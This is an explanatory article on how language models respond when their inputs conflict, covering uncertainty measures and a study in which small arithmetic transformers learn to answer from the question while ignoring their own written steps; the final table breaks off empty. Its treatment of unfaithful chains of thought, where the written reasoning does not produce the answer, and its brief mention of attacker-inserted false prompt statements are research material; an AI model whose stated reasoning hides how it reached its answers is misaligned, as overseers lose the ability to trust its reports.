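# How language models answer when their inputs contradict each other

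## What a language model outputs, and how its inputs can disagree

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on networks of this kind. The input text often comes from several sources, such as a person's question, web pages added by a search tool, and reasoning the model wrote a moment earlier. The network has also learned facts in training, which influence the output without appearing in the input text.

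These sources can contradict each other. A web page may name a chief executive who has since left, or a line of the model's reasoning may contain an arithmetic error. The network still computes its probabilities, because it cannot skip a step. How far anyone can trust the answer depends on those probabilities when the sources disagree.

### From text to probabilities

The network works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each step it takes all the tokens so far (the context) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a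 toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Most current models compute the scores with a transformer, a network whose layers let each position in the text use information from the positions before it.

A separate procedure then picks one token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems sample after adjusting the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 brings all four words close to a quarter each. The confidence of the final text therefore depends partly on a setting that an engineer or user chose. Someone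 who sees only the chosen word cannot tell whether its probability was 0.95 or 0.27.

Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of real text and computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The token that came next counts as the correct prediction even if it was a mistake in the original text.

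This first stage is pretraining, and Jurafsky and Martin describe two more. Instruction tuning applies the same loss to instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment then uses reinforcement learning or similar methods to train the model to favour responses that people accepted over ones they rejected.

### The model's own text as input

Once the procedure has picked a token, it appends that token to the context and runs the network again. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model would probably output "Charles" first. With "Charles" in the context, "Darwin" becomes the most likely continuation. The network processes "Charles", its own earlier output, by the same mechanism as it would if the user had typed it. Chat systems insert markers, which are also tokens in the context, to show who wrote each part, and a model can learn in training to treat the parts differently.

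During pretraining, unlike in ordinary use, the context always consists of the real text, even where the network gave another token a higher probability. This is called teacher forcing. Pretraining therefore gives the network no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, though the training text contains many mistakes made by people.

This matters most for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In 2022, researchers obtained these steps by asking for them in the prompt. According to Olev's university lecture *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the shift to models trained to write them took place in 2024–2026. In both cases, the steps become part of the input the network uses to compute the answer. If the steps contain an error, the question points to one answer and the reasoning points to another.

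### A question and a step that disagree

A very small case makes the problem exact. It comes from Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, who trained small transformers on chains of arithmetic, some of them with deliberate errors. The arithmetic is modulo 97: only the remainder after division by 97 counts, so every answer lies between 0 and 96, and one less than 0 is 96. One of their chains runs:

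2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96

The question is 2×9−19. The step carries out the multiplication, giving 18−19, and the subtraction then gives −1, which is 96 modulo 97. The vocabulary has 101 tokens: the 97 numbers, three operators and the arrow. The answer is the last of the chain's eleven tokens, so the network computes it from the ten before it, which contain both the question and the step.

Now change the 18 to 40:

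2×9−19 → 40−19 → ?

The step implies 21, while the question still implies 96. What should the model output?

The right answer depends on how the contradiction arose. If someone miscopied the step, the answer is 96. But the slip could just as well be in the question. Perhaps it originally read 2×20−19 and somebody typed 9 in place of 20, in which case 40−19 is correct and the answer is 21. If both parts contain slips, the answer is most likely some third number. The ten tokens alone don't show which of these happened. To predict well, a network must also estimate how often each kind of slip occurs, which it could only learn from its training data.

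A model could respond in at least five ways:

- It can follow the step and put all its probability on 21. This is stepwise reasoning: the network computes the answer from the written step, whatever the question was.
- It can follow the question and put everything on 96. This is skip-step reasoning, and here the written step has no influence on the answer at all.
- It can split its probability between 96 and 21, evenly or in some other proportion.
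- It can spread its probability over all 97 numbers, about 1% each. This is the uniform distribution.
- It can write in words that something is wrong.

The table below shows the loss that each numerical response risks. It uses natural logarithms and treats each response as a pure case. A real softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 0, so a real network's loss would be very large but finite where the table has "no limit".

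| Response | Loss if the answer is 96 | Loss if the answer is 21 | Loss if it is another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 21 | no limit | 0 | no limit |
| All on 96 | 0 | no limit | no limit |
| Half on each | 0.69 | 0.69 | no limit |
| Even spread over 97 | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.57 |

The even spread is the only row whose loss stays finite whatever the correct answer is, though it looks like a poor choice because it ignores two good candidates. Real networks can also produce mixtures of the rows, for instance with most of the probability on 96 and 21 and a little spread over everything else. To tell such mixtures apart, researchers use entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and KL divergence, which measures how far they are from one of the pure responses.

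A single printed answer doesn't show how the network distributed its probability. An output of "21" may come from a network that put all its probability on 21, from one that split its probability, or from a random draw among 97 answers. Greedy decoding can hide a split entirely, because a network that gives 96 a probability of 0.51 and 21 a probability of 0.49 would output 96 every time.

The small arithmetic transformers cannot produce the verbal response, because their vocabulary has no words, but a large model could follow the arrow with "Wait, 2×9 is 18". Wang and colleagues describe statements like "I'm not sure" as a way for a model's internal uncertainty to reach the text. But if nearly all the probability sits on "Wait", the entropy at that position is close to 0, as it would be for a confident answer, even though the sentence expresses doubt.

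### Kinds of conflict

A conflict, in the sense used from here on, exists when two parts of what a model relies on imply different answers to the same question. In the altered chain, the question conflicts with the model's own reasoning. (Researchers often insert the faulty step themselves, so that they know exactly where the fault lies.)

Passages can also conflict with each other, in which case both answers appear in the text. A search tool may return an old article and a new one that name different people as head of the same company, or a page of deliberate misinformation alongside an accurate one.

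When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, only one of the two answers appears in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses prompts that state "The capital of Poland is London" and then ask for the capital of Poland. The other answer, Warsaw, can only come from the model's weights. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives a more ordinary example, in which a passage names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, while the model's training data named Andy Jassy.

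Whether a model should rely on its prompt or on what it learned in training depends on the case. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a prompt may report the result of the 2026 World Cup final to a model whose training ended before the match, and then the model should rely on the prompt. It should not do so when an attacker has inserted a false statement into the prompt, even though the two prompts have the same structure.

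Whether this kind of conflict exists depends on what the model has learned. If a model never learned the capital of Poland, the false sentence contradicts nothing in its memory, so an answer of "London" doesn't show that text overrides memory in that model.

Finally, examples in a prompt can conflict with each other. Users often show a model a few solved cases, called demonstrations, before the case they want solved. The model's weights don't change, so it has to infer the pattern from the context alone. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupt one demonstration so that it follows a different rule from the rest. Suppose a prompt contains 3 ? 4 = 7, then 5 ? 2 = 7, then 2 ? 6 = 12, and ends with 4 ? 1. Two examples fit addition, which gives 5, and one fits multiplication, which gives 4. Jiao and colleagues require that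 the model do no better than chance without the demonstrations, that the correct demonstrations clearly outnumber the corrupted one, and that each count as equally good evidence for the rule. Under those conditions a majority vote gives the right answer, but it can't settle the altered arithmetic chain, where the conflict is one against one.

The usual names for these conflicts come from a survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024). It divides them into context-memory conflict (text against learned knowledge), inter-context conflict (one piece of text against another) and intra-memory conflict. Context includes user prompts, dialogue history and retrieved documents. Intra-memory conflict needs no contradiction in the input; a model gives different answers to differently phrased versions of one question because its training data were inconsistent. *Where Knowledge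 Collides* (2026) adds that an experimenter can partly control a context-memory conflict by changing the context, but can't control a conflict inside the weights this way.

Conflicts between passages and between demonstrations are both types of inter-context conflict. The altered arithmetic chain is also closest to this category, since the question and the step are in the same context, but it fits only loosely because neither 96 nor 21 appears in the ten tokens. The network has to compute both, 21 with one operation and 96 with two, using arithmetic it learned in training. If it cannot multiply modulo 97, it has no second answer that conflicts with the step.

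*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the three-way division to AI agents and classifies a conflict between an agent's memory and its skills as inter-context conflict. This can be confusing because "memory" here means stored records that the system places in the prompt, not knowledge in the weights.

Liu and Roth's survey has a much wider scope, covering contradictions among texts on the web, disagreements among the people who label training data, and conflicts that arise when a model is in use. This last area includes conflicts between context and memory, as well as inconsistencies within one model and between different models. The wider scheme is useful for tracing where contradictions come from, but the older division is more convenient for describing what a network outputs given a particular input.

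### Missing, irrelevant and ambiguous inputs

Some inputs cause trouble because information is missing, not because they contain a conflict. If the first number and the step are deleted from the arithmetic chain, only "_×9−19" remains. Because 97 is prime, each of the 97 possible values of the blank leads to a different answer, so if all the values are equally likely, the network should spread its probability evenly over the 97 answers. The altered chain still contains evidence, and 96 and 21 are better candidates than, say, 50, unless errors in both parts at once are common. A network that outputs the same even spread for both chains is ignoring the contradictory evidence in the altered one.

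Irrelevant text doesn't imply any answer to the question. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) gives two examples based on the facts that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and died in London. If the question is where the author of *Middlemarch* died, the sentence "Carl Sagan works at Cornell University" is a distraction. "The author of Middlemarch is Jean Genet" is a conflict, even though it mentions no place of death, because it replaces a fact on which the answer depends. A distraction may still change a model's output, but any resulting error doesn't come from a contradiction.

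Disagreements caused by ambiguous wording are the hardest to separate from other kinds. If a question asks for George Washington's occupation, one source may describe the first president of the United States and another a jazz trombonist born in 1907. Both are right, about different men. The first COVID-19 vaccine that "our government" authorized also depends on which government is meant. Liu and Roth count ambiguity among the causes of factual conflict, and a model that receives two such passages may have no easy way to tell that they are compatible. But checking the sources won't resolve the disagreement, because neither is false. Liu and Roth recommend that a system ask a clarifying question when the wording is ambiguous, reason over the evidence when factual claims contradict each other, and present several perspectives when opinions differ. They also note that research so far lacks frameworks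 for telling these cases apart.

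## Measuring uncertainty in the output and which source it followed

Prediction entropy condenses a network's output probabilities into one number. If the network gives the possible answers the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where Σ stands for a sum over all the answers, and an answer with probability 0 adds nothing. H is 0 when one answer has all the probability. An even split between two answers gives ln 2, or 0.69, and an even spread over the 97 answers of the arithmetic task gives ln 97, or 4.57, which is the maximum there. The unit is the nat, as for the loss. Papers that use logarithms to base 2 report bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

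Wang and colleagues compute the entropy at the final answer and average it over 1,000 test questions. Because the network writes its own step each time, the average mixes chains in which the question and step agree with chains in which they don't. Suppose the two disagree in a tenth of a network's chains, and the network spreads its probability evenly over all answers in those chains but is certain in the rest. Its average entropy is 0.46. A network that splits its probability evenly between two answers in two thirds of its chains and is certain in the rest has the same average.

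KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is 0 if p and q are equal, and swapping p and q generally changes the result. If q is the uniform distribution over K answers, the formula reduces to ln K − H, so the "KL to uniform" that Wang and colleagues plot falls by exactly as much as the entropy H rises. It adds information beyond entropy only because they compute it on a different set of examples, the chains in which question and step disagree. On those chains, the first network in the last paragraph scores 0, while an even split between two answers scores 3.88.

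### What entropy hides

In the altered chain, the question implies 96 and the step implies 21. A network that gives each of them a probability of 50% has an entropy of 0.69. A second network has the same entropy if it gives 96 a probability of 91.3% and spreads the other 8.7% evenly over the 96 remaining numbers, about 0.09% each. The second network strongly favors 96 and gives 21 no more weight than the other 95 numbers. KL to uniform is also the same for both networks, since it depends only on H and K. If the correct answer is 21, however, the first network has a loss of 0.69 and the second a loss of 7.01.

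A report on how a model handles a conflict should give the probability of each competing answer and the total probability of all other outputs, along with the entropy.

The same problem arises when researchers know the exact probabilities. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. In one, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching of 20 symbols, pair by pair. After twelve pairs, eight symbols remain for the next match, all equally likely, so the correct entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. A network could produce that entropy while spreading its probability evenly over the wrong eight symbols. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also computed the KL divergence between the network's output and the exact probabilities (0.0008 nats for symbols not yet matched) and the total variation distance, half the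 sum of the absolute differences (0.027). Both are small, so in this case the entropy matched because the probabilities were nearly correct.

### Average entropy and average loss

Entropy depends only on the network's output, while the loss also depends on which answer is correct. Comparing the two is an easy way to check whether the network's confidence is justified.

Among the cases where a predictor outputs a given set of probabilities q, let rᵢ be the share in which answer i is correct. The predictor is calibrated if rᵢ = qᵢ for every answer i and every q it outputs. Its average loss over the cases with output q is −Σ rᵢ ln qᵢ, which under calibration equals −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, the entropy of q. A calibrated predictor's mean loss over the whole data set therefore equals its mean entropy.

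If a network always puts 90% on one of two answers and 10% on the other, its entropy is 0.33. If the 90% answer is correct only 70% of the time, the network's mean loss is 0.76. A mean loss above the mean entropy is a sign of overconfidence.

A gap between mean loss and mean entropy shows that a network is miscalibrated, but equality doesn't show that it is calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. An even spread always passes the check, since its loss and entropy are both ln 97. Even a calibrated network may not have used all its evidence. Over all the conflicting chains that Wang and colleagues generate, each of the 97 numbers is correct equally often, so a network that outputs an even spread on every chain is calibrated even though it ignores both 96 and 21. Agarwal and colleagues show that a network reaches the lowest possible average loss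 by outputting the true probabilities given everything in the input. Such a network would have equal mean loss and mean entropy, but so would many networks with a much higher loss.

### Changing the step to see what happens

None of these numbers indicates which source an answer came from. When the question and the step agree, the network outputs 96 whichever one it used. To find out which it used, Wang and colleagues let the network write its step, replace the step's first number with a random one from 0 to 96, and compare the outputs before and after.

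The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of cases in which the most probable answer stays the same after a step is changed. It is 1 for a pure skip-step network and about 0.01 for a pure stepwise network, because a randomly drawn replacement has a 1 in 97 chance of being the original number. The interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) is the average KL divergence from the output before the change to the output after it. It is 0 if the step has no influence and large if the output shifts a lot.

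The table assumes that the network gave 96 a probability of 1 before the step changed from 18−19 to 40−19. The third column shows how much this one case adds to the IDS average.

| Output after the change | Most probable answer | KL from before to after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 96 | unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| All on 21 | changed | no limit | 0 |
| 51% on 96, 49% on 21 | unchanged | 0.67 | 0.69 |
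| 49% on 96, 51% on 21 | changed | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Even spread over 97 | nearly always changed | 4.57 | 4.57 |

INR gives the two near-even splits opposite extreme scores, though they hardly differ. It also gives an even spread almost the same score as stepwise reasoning, because chance decides which of 97 nearly equal answers comes top. A low INR therefore shows that the step matters, but not that the network followed it. Showing that also requires checking that the new top answer is 21, the one the new step implies.

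IDS does distinguish these cases, but high values are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report an IDS of 24.7 on data without errors, which means that the old answer typically kept a probability of about 2 in 100 billion after the change. When they swapped the positions of the question and the step in the training data, the IDS was 26.0. A gap of that size reflects how extreme the network's scores are and is almost no evidence of how much it relies on the step.

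Wang and colleagues also use two reasoning inconsistency ratios (RIRs), which compare the chains a network writes with the correct ones and need no intervention. RIR₁ is the share of chains with a wrong step that still end in the right answer. RIR₂ is the share of chains with a right answer that contain a wrong step. Suppose a network writes 1,000 chains, and 100 contain a wrong step. If 90 of those 100 and all the other 900 end in the right answer, RIR₁ is 90/100, or 0.90, and RIR₂ is 90/990, or about 0.09.

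RIR₁ is more informative than RIR₂. If only the first number in a step is wrong, the step always gives a wrong result, so a right answer must have come from the question or from luck. RIR₂ is low in the example mainly because wrong steps are rare. To compare networks trained with different amounts of noise, Wang and colleagues divide RIR₂ by the share of chains with a wrong step, which gives 0.91 here. Both ratios depend on the network's own mistakes, which are few if the network is accurate, and RIR₁ is undefined for a network that never writes a wrong step. An intervention creates the disagreement on purpose, so the evidence on stepwise and skip-step reasoning rests mostly on INR.

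### Labelling a network by the nearest of three references

To track how a network changes during training, Wang and colleagues label its behaviour as stepwise, skip-step or mixed. They compute the KL divergence from the network's output to three references: certainty in the step's answer, certainty in the question's answer, and the uniform distribution. They then choose the label according to which divergence is smallest.

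The first difficulty is division by zero. A reference that is certain of 21 gives every other answer a probability of 0. A softmax always puts some probability on those other answers, so the KL divergence from the network's output to that reference is infinite. Both certain references would therefore be infinitely far from every real network, and the uniform distribution would always be the closest. The usual remedy is smoothing, which gives the other answers a tiny probability in the reference. Wang and colleagues plot finite values for all three references, so they must have handled the zeros somehow, but their paper doesn't give a smoothing value.

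The amount of smoothing can decide the label. Suppose a network splits its probability evenly between the answers 96 and 21, a case the scheme has no category for. If the smoothed references leave one millionth of their probability for the other 96 possible answers, the split is 8.50 nats from each certain reference and 3.88 from uniform, so the scheme labels it mixed. If they leave 2%, the distance to each certain reference drops to 3.56, and stepwise and skip-step tie exactly.

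The classification also depends on which chains are averaged. Wang and colleagues average the distance to uniform over only the conflicting chains, but they average the other two distances over all the chains the network generates. When the question and step agree, both certain references give the same answer, and a competent network is close to both. If a tenth of the chains conflict, the 8.50 therefore falls to an average of 0.85, while the distance to uniform stays at 3.88. The same even split, with the same smoothing, is then no longer classified as mixed.

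Wang and colleagues' labels may still be correct. A network very close to the uniform distribution would be labelled "mixed" under any of these conventions, and their curves for KL to uniform fall to about 0. But the label can't show whether an intermediate network has moved probability away from both candidates or is dividing it between them. Measuring the probabilities of the question's answer, the step's answer and everything else on conflicting chains only would distinguish these very different responses. The entropy should be reported too, because a network that follows the question in half the chains and the step in the other half averages 50% on each answer, as does a network that splits its probability evenly in every chain. The entropy is close to 0 for the first network and 0.69 for the second.

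### Token entropy in large models

A large model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens rather than 97 numbers. Its answer may be a sentence, and the company that runs it may not reveal the model's probabilities.

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave an OpenAI model number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 or with 15, depending on which of the permitted formulas produced it. They then checked whether the valid answer that the model did not choose still ranked above every wrong answer. Usually it did, which revealed an alternative that greedy decoding hides. The interface showed only the five most probable tokens, so they counted a test as failed if a wrong answer was among the five and the other valid answer wasn't. The method compares only ranks, so a valid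 alternative with 2% probability can pass as easily as one with 49%. Still, it is a more direct test than entropy of whether a model has kept both candidates.

Token entropy is the formula for H applied to the whole vocabulary at one position in the text. It takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities, but an exact value requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) tracks token entropy through a chain of thought by splitting the text at blank lines and averaging the entropy of the tokens in each piece.

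An average of this kind mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about wording. A model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when the result is already fixed. Conversely, a chain may contain one uncertain choice, after which every token is nearly certain. For example, if a stepwise network writes 18−19 half the time and 40−19 the other half, its entropy at the answer is zero in both cases, even though its answer varies from run to run.

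*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but that five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The two results can't come from the same set of probabilities. If D had a probability above 0.999, three other letters would appear in five draws less than once in a hundred million attempts. The sampling must have differed, perhaps in its temperature or its prompt. Token entropy is a property of one exact input and one setting, and it can be a poor guide to what happens when either changes.

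### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer the same question ten times. A second model grouped two answers together if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the answers, so seven answers of Warsaw and three of London give 0.61 nats.

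This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose probabilities are unavailable. It requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes an alternative that takes less compute, a small classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, but it requires access to those activations.

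When sources conflict, the groups of answers are more useful than the entropy computed from them, because they show which source each answer agrees with. If the model writes a new chain of thought for each sample, the variation in its answers also reflects differences in the steps it wrote. To measure how the model responds to one faulty step, a researcher has to keep that step fixed and sample only what comes after it.

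Ten samples give only a coarse estimate of entropy. The entropy of ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, even if the model spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers. A model that gives a rival answer with 10% probability will still produce ten identical answers about 35% of the time, for a measured entropy of 0. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the simple estimate is too low on average, and proposes a correction that, at ten samples, had the smallest error of the comparable methods tested.

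The grouping can also go wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The model that grouped the answers put these in separate groups, so a difference in detail looked like uncertainty.

By design, semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues said this explicitly, and later tests support it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found both correct answers and confident errors among questions with semantic entropy near zero. On questions built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, a small gap compared with the spread within each group. A model that always follows a false passage would also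 have a semantic entropy of 0.

### Two confidence scores that are not entropy

Wang and colleagues cite two papers as precedents for using entropy to measure uncertainty, but each paper's main score is a different measure. The difference matters when a model's inputs contradict each other.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-certainty. This is KL(U‖p), the divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's output distribution p, computed at each position in the response and then averaged. The reverse order, KL(p‖U), gives ln K − H. With U first, the score at each position is an average over the vocabulary in which every token has equal weight, however improbable. The measure comes from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), which also gives a variant that differs only by a constant.

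*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by averaging the negative log-probabilities of the k most probable tokens. Higher values mean higher confidence because most of these tokens are not the model's first choice. The more certain the model is of its first choice, the less probability is left for the others, and the larger their negative log-probabilities become.

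Here are both scores for the arithmetic example, with k = 20. In the first two rows, the remaining answers have a total probability of one millionth.

| Output | Entropy | Self-certainty | Confidence (top 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all on 96 | 0.00 | 13.62 | 17.46 |
| Half on 96, half on 21 | 0.69 | 13.43 | 16.60 |
| 91.3% on 96, the rest spread evenly | 0.69 | 2.36 | 6.66 |
| Even spread over 97 | 4.57 | 0 | 4.57 |

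Both scores rate an even split between two answers almost as highly as certainty, and far above an output that puts 91.3% on one answer. This is because they mainly measure how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. A high score at the answer is therefore not evidence that the model has resolved a conflict. Both groups of researchers designed their scores to rank long chains of thought, not for this situation, and the comparison may come out differently over thousands of tokens.

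Computing self-certainty requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, while the top-k score requires only k of them. Both take little computation for a single response. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the only reward in training. This worked about as well on mathematics tests as rewarding correct answers. A high score is weaker evidence after such training, because the training raised the score.

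Fu and colleagues argue that averaging confidence over a whole reasoning chain can hide where the reasoning failed. They instead average it over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens and score the chain by its lowest window. They discard or stop low-scoring chains and take a weighted vote among the rest. The method takes a lot of computation because it generates many chains, up to 512 per problem in their experiments, though stopping early reduced the number of tokens by as much as 84.7%.

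The lowest window also has a flaw. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 8,000 chains from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the score mostly tracked chain length. Confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer chain has more chances to drift low. When Mallappa followed single chains on competition mathematics from 2,048 tokens to 6,144, the lowest window fell by 0.74. With the same tokens shuffled, which destroys the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15. Once adjusted for length, the score no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. This result may not carry over to larger models, since Mallappa tested one small model and Fu and colleagues tested five with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Still, anyone comparing the scores of two chains should compare their lengths first.

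Mallappa also measured the model's confidence around words such as "Wait". Confidence dropped sharply at the word, by about 1.3 standard deviations on the competition problems, and recovered over about 50 tokens. In that model, at least, expressions of doubt tended to coincide with less certain output.

### Attention entropy

Attention entropy, despite its similar name, measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over the text so far. In each layer of a transformer, components called attention heads give each position in that text a weight, which determines how much information the network takes from it. The weights of one head add up to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) average the weights over all the heads in a layer, compute the entropy, and divide it by ln N, where N is the number of positions the network can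 draw on. The result ranges from 0, when all the attention is on one position, to 1, when it is spread evenly over all of them.

Attention entropy measures how widely a model spreads its attention over tokens, which can differ from how uncertain its output is. A model could attend to just the three tokens of 40−19 and be certain of 21, or attend to the same tokens and spread probability evenly across possible answers. Across 97,995 tokens, Li and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.19 between attention entropy and output entropy, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Computing attention entropy takes a single run but requires the internal attention weights, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Averaging over heads also hides cases where one head attends to the question and another to the step, a difference that would matter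 in a conflict.

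## Stepwise, skip-step and mixed reasoning in transformers trained on noisy arithmetic

Wang and colleagues designed their experiment so that a small transformer could learn to compute the answer from either the question or the step. They generated two million arithmetic chains, put errors into some questions and some steps at controlled rates, and recorded which of the two the transformer used as training went on.

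### The training data

Each chain starts out as correct arithmetic. A program draws a, b and c at random from the numbers 0 to 96 and writes

a×b±c → d±c → e

Here d is the product a×b and e is the answer, both modulo 97, and ± is a plus or minus sign, the same in both places. The program then adds errors, which Wang and colleagues call noise. With probability ε₁ it replaces a number in the question with a random one, and with probability ε₂, independently, it replaces d in the step. It never changes e, so the training data always contains the answer to the original, correct chain.

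Suppose the original chain is 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96. An error in the step might change it to 2×9−19 → 40−19 → 96, where only the question still leads to 96. An error in the question might change it to 2×30−19 → 18−19 → 96, where only the step does. If both contain errors, neither leads to 96 except by coincidence. So if ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise levels in the question and the step, a network that always computes the answer from the question is right in about 1−ε₁ of the chains, and one that always uses the step is right in about 1−ε₂.

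The transformer is tiny by current standards, with three layers, two attention heads per layer, and 128 numbers to represent each token. Wang and colleagues trained it for 62,500 weight updates, which took about 50 minutes on a single graphics card. The loss covers only the tokens from the first arrow onwards, so the network is trained to produce the step and the answer but not the question.

About 1.8 million questions are possible, and two million random chains include roughly two thirds of them. A network that had only memorised its training chains would fail on most of the remaining third. The network eventually answers about 99% of random test questions correctly, so it must be doing the arithmetic.

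### Three rules for the answer

Wang and colleagues write e₁ for the question and e₂ for the step. Let f(e₁) be the value of the question, f₂(e₂) the value of the step, and f̂₂(e₁, e₂) the network's prediction of the answer with both in its context. They define the three modes of reasoning by what this prediction approximately equals.

| Mode | f̂₂(e₁, e₂) is approximately | Answer to 2×9−19 → 18−19 | Answer to 2×9−19 → 40−19 |
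|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | f₂(e₂) | 96 | 21 |
| Skip-step | f(e₁) | 96 | 96 |
| Mixed | the shared value if f(e₁) = f₂(e₂), otherwise a uniform random draw | 96 | any of the 97 numbers, equally likely |

In all three modes, the network uses the question to write the step. The modes differ only in what the network then uses to compute the answer.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it produces the answer that follows it, and Wang and colleagues count only the stepwise mode as faithful. A faithful network can still be wrong, because it carries any error in the step into its answer. A skip-step network can write a wrong step and still get the answer right.

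The mixed rule is an odd conjecture about what the network does. To apply it, a network must work out both values, compare them, and discard both if they differ. A network that split its probability between 96 and 21 would also use both sources, but it would not fit the rule. Evidence for the mixed mode therefore has to show that the output is nearly uniform when the question and step conflict, not merely less certain.

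### Four phases in one training run

In the main run, 1% of the questions and 10% of the steps contain errors (ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.1). The question is therefore the more reliable source, and a network optimized only for the final result would use it from the start.

The network goes through four phases. In the first, which takes fewer than 1,000 training steps, it learns the format, putting operators and arrows in the right positions. In the second, it becomes stepwise. When it predicts the answer, it gives the step's value a probability close to 1, and its accuracy levels off at about 90%, as expected from the error rate in the steps.

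In the third phase, the output moves away from the step's value. On chains where the question and step conflict, the KL divergence from the network's output to the uniform distribution falls to about 0, which is strong evidence for the conjectured rule. A network that kept just 10% of its probability on each of the two candidates would score 0.29 on such a chain. Because KL divergence is never negative, high and low values can't cancel out, so an average near 0 means that almost every conflicting chain produces a nearly uniform output.

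Accuracy stays flat during this phase, so the accuracy curve alone doesn't show that the network has changed its method. The mixed rule gives the right answer in the 89% of chains where neither expression contains an error, and almost never in the rest. A stepwise network is right in 90% of chains.

In the last phase the network becomes skip-step, and accuracy climbs to about 99%.

Training moves the network out of the stepwise mode before this improves accuracy, because the change lowers the loss. A network that uses only the step has no way to distinguish sound steps from faulty ones, so the best it can do is give the step's value 90% probability on every chain and spread the other 10% over the remaining numbers. Its loss is then 0.11 when the step is sound and 6.87 when it isn't, for an average of 0.78. Under the mixed rule, the loss is near 0 on the 89% of chains that agree and 4.57 on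 the rest, for an average of 0.50. A network that relies on the question and leaves 1% probability for errors has an average loss of about 0.10. Consistent with these figures, Wang and colleagues found that most of the sharp drops in training loss coincided with a change of mode.

Wang and colleagues report that the average prediction entropy rises temporarily as the network enters the mixed phase, even though the loss keeps falling. They interpret the rise as the network encoding uncertainty about inconsistent reasoning. But a calibrated stepwise network would have an average entropy equal to its loss, 0.78, and a network that followed the mixed rule exactly would have an average of about 0.50, so entropy should fall as the network moves from the stepwise phase to the mixed phase. Since it rose, the real network must have differed from at least one of these two. It may have been overconfident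 in the stepwise phase, or it may have spread its probability in the mixed phase even on some consistent chains. The divergence from uniform on conflicting chains is therefore better evidence for the mixed mode than the rise in average entropy.

### Other noise levels

Wang and colleagues tracked two more runs in the same detail. The middle columns below show the accuracy a network can reach at these noise levels if it uses only one source.

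| Errors in questions (ε₁) | Errors in steps (ε₂) | Accuracy from the step alone | Accuracy from the question alone | Mode at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
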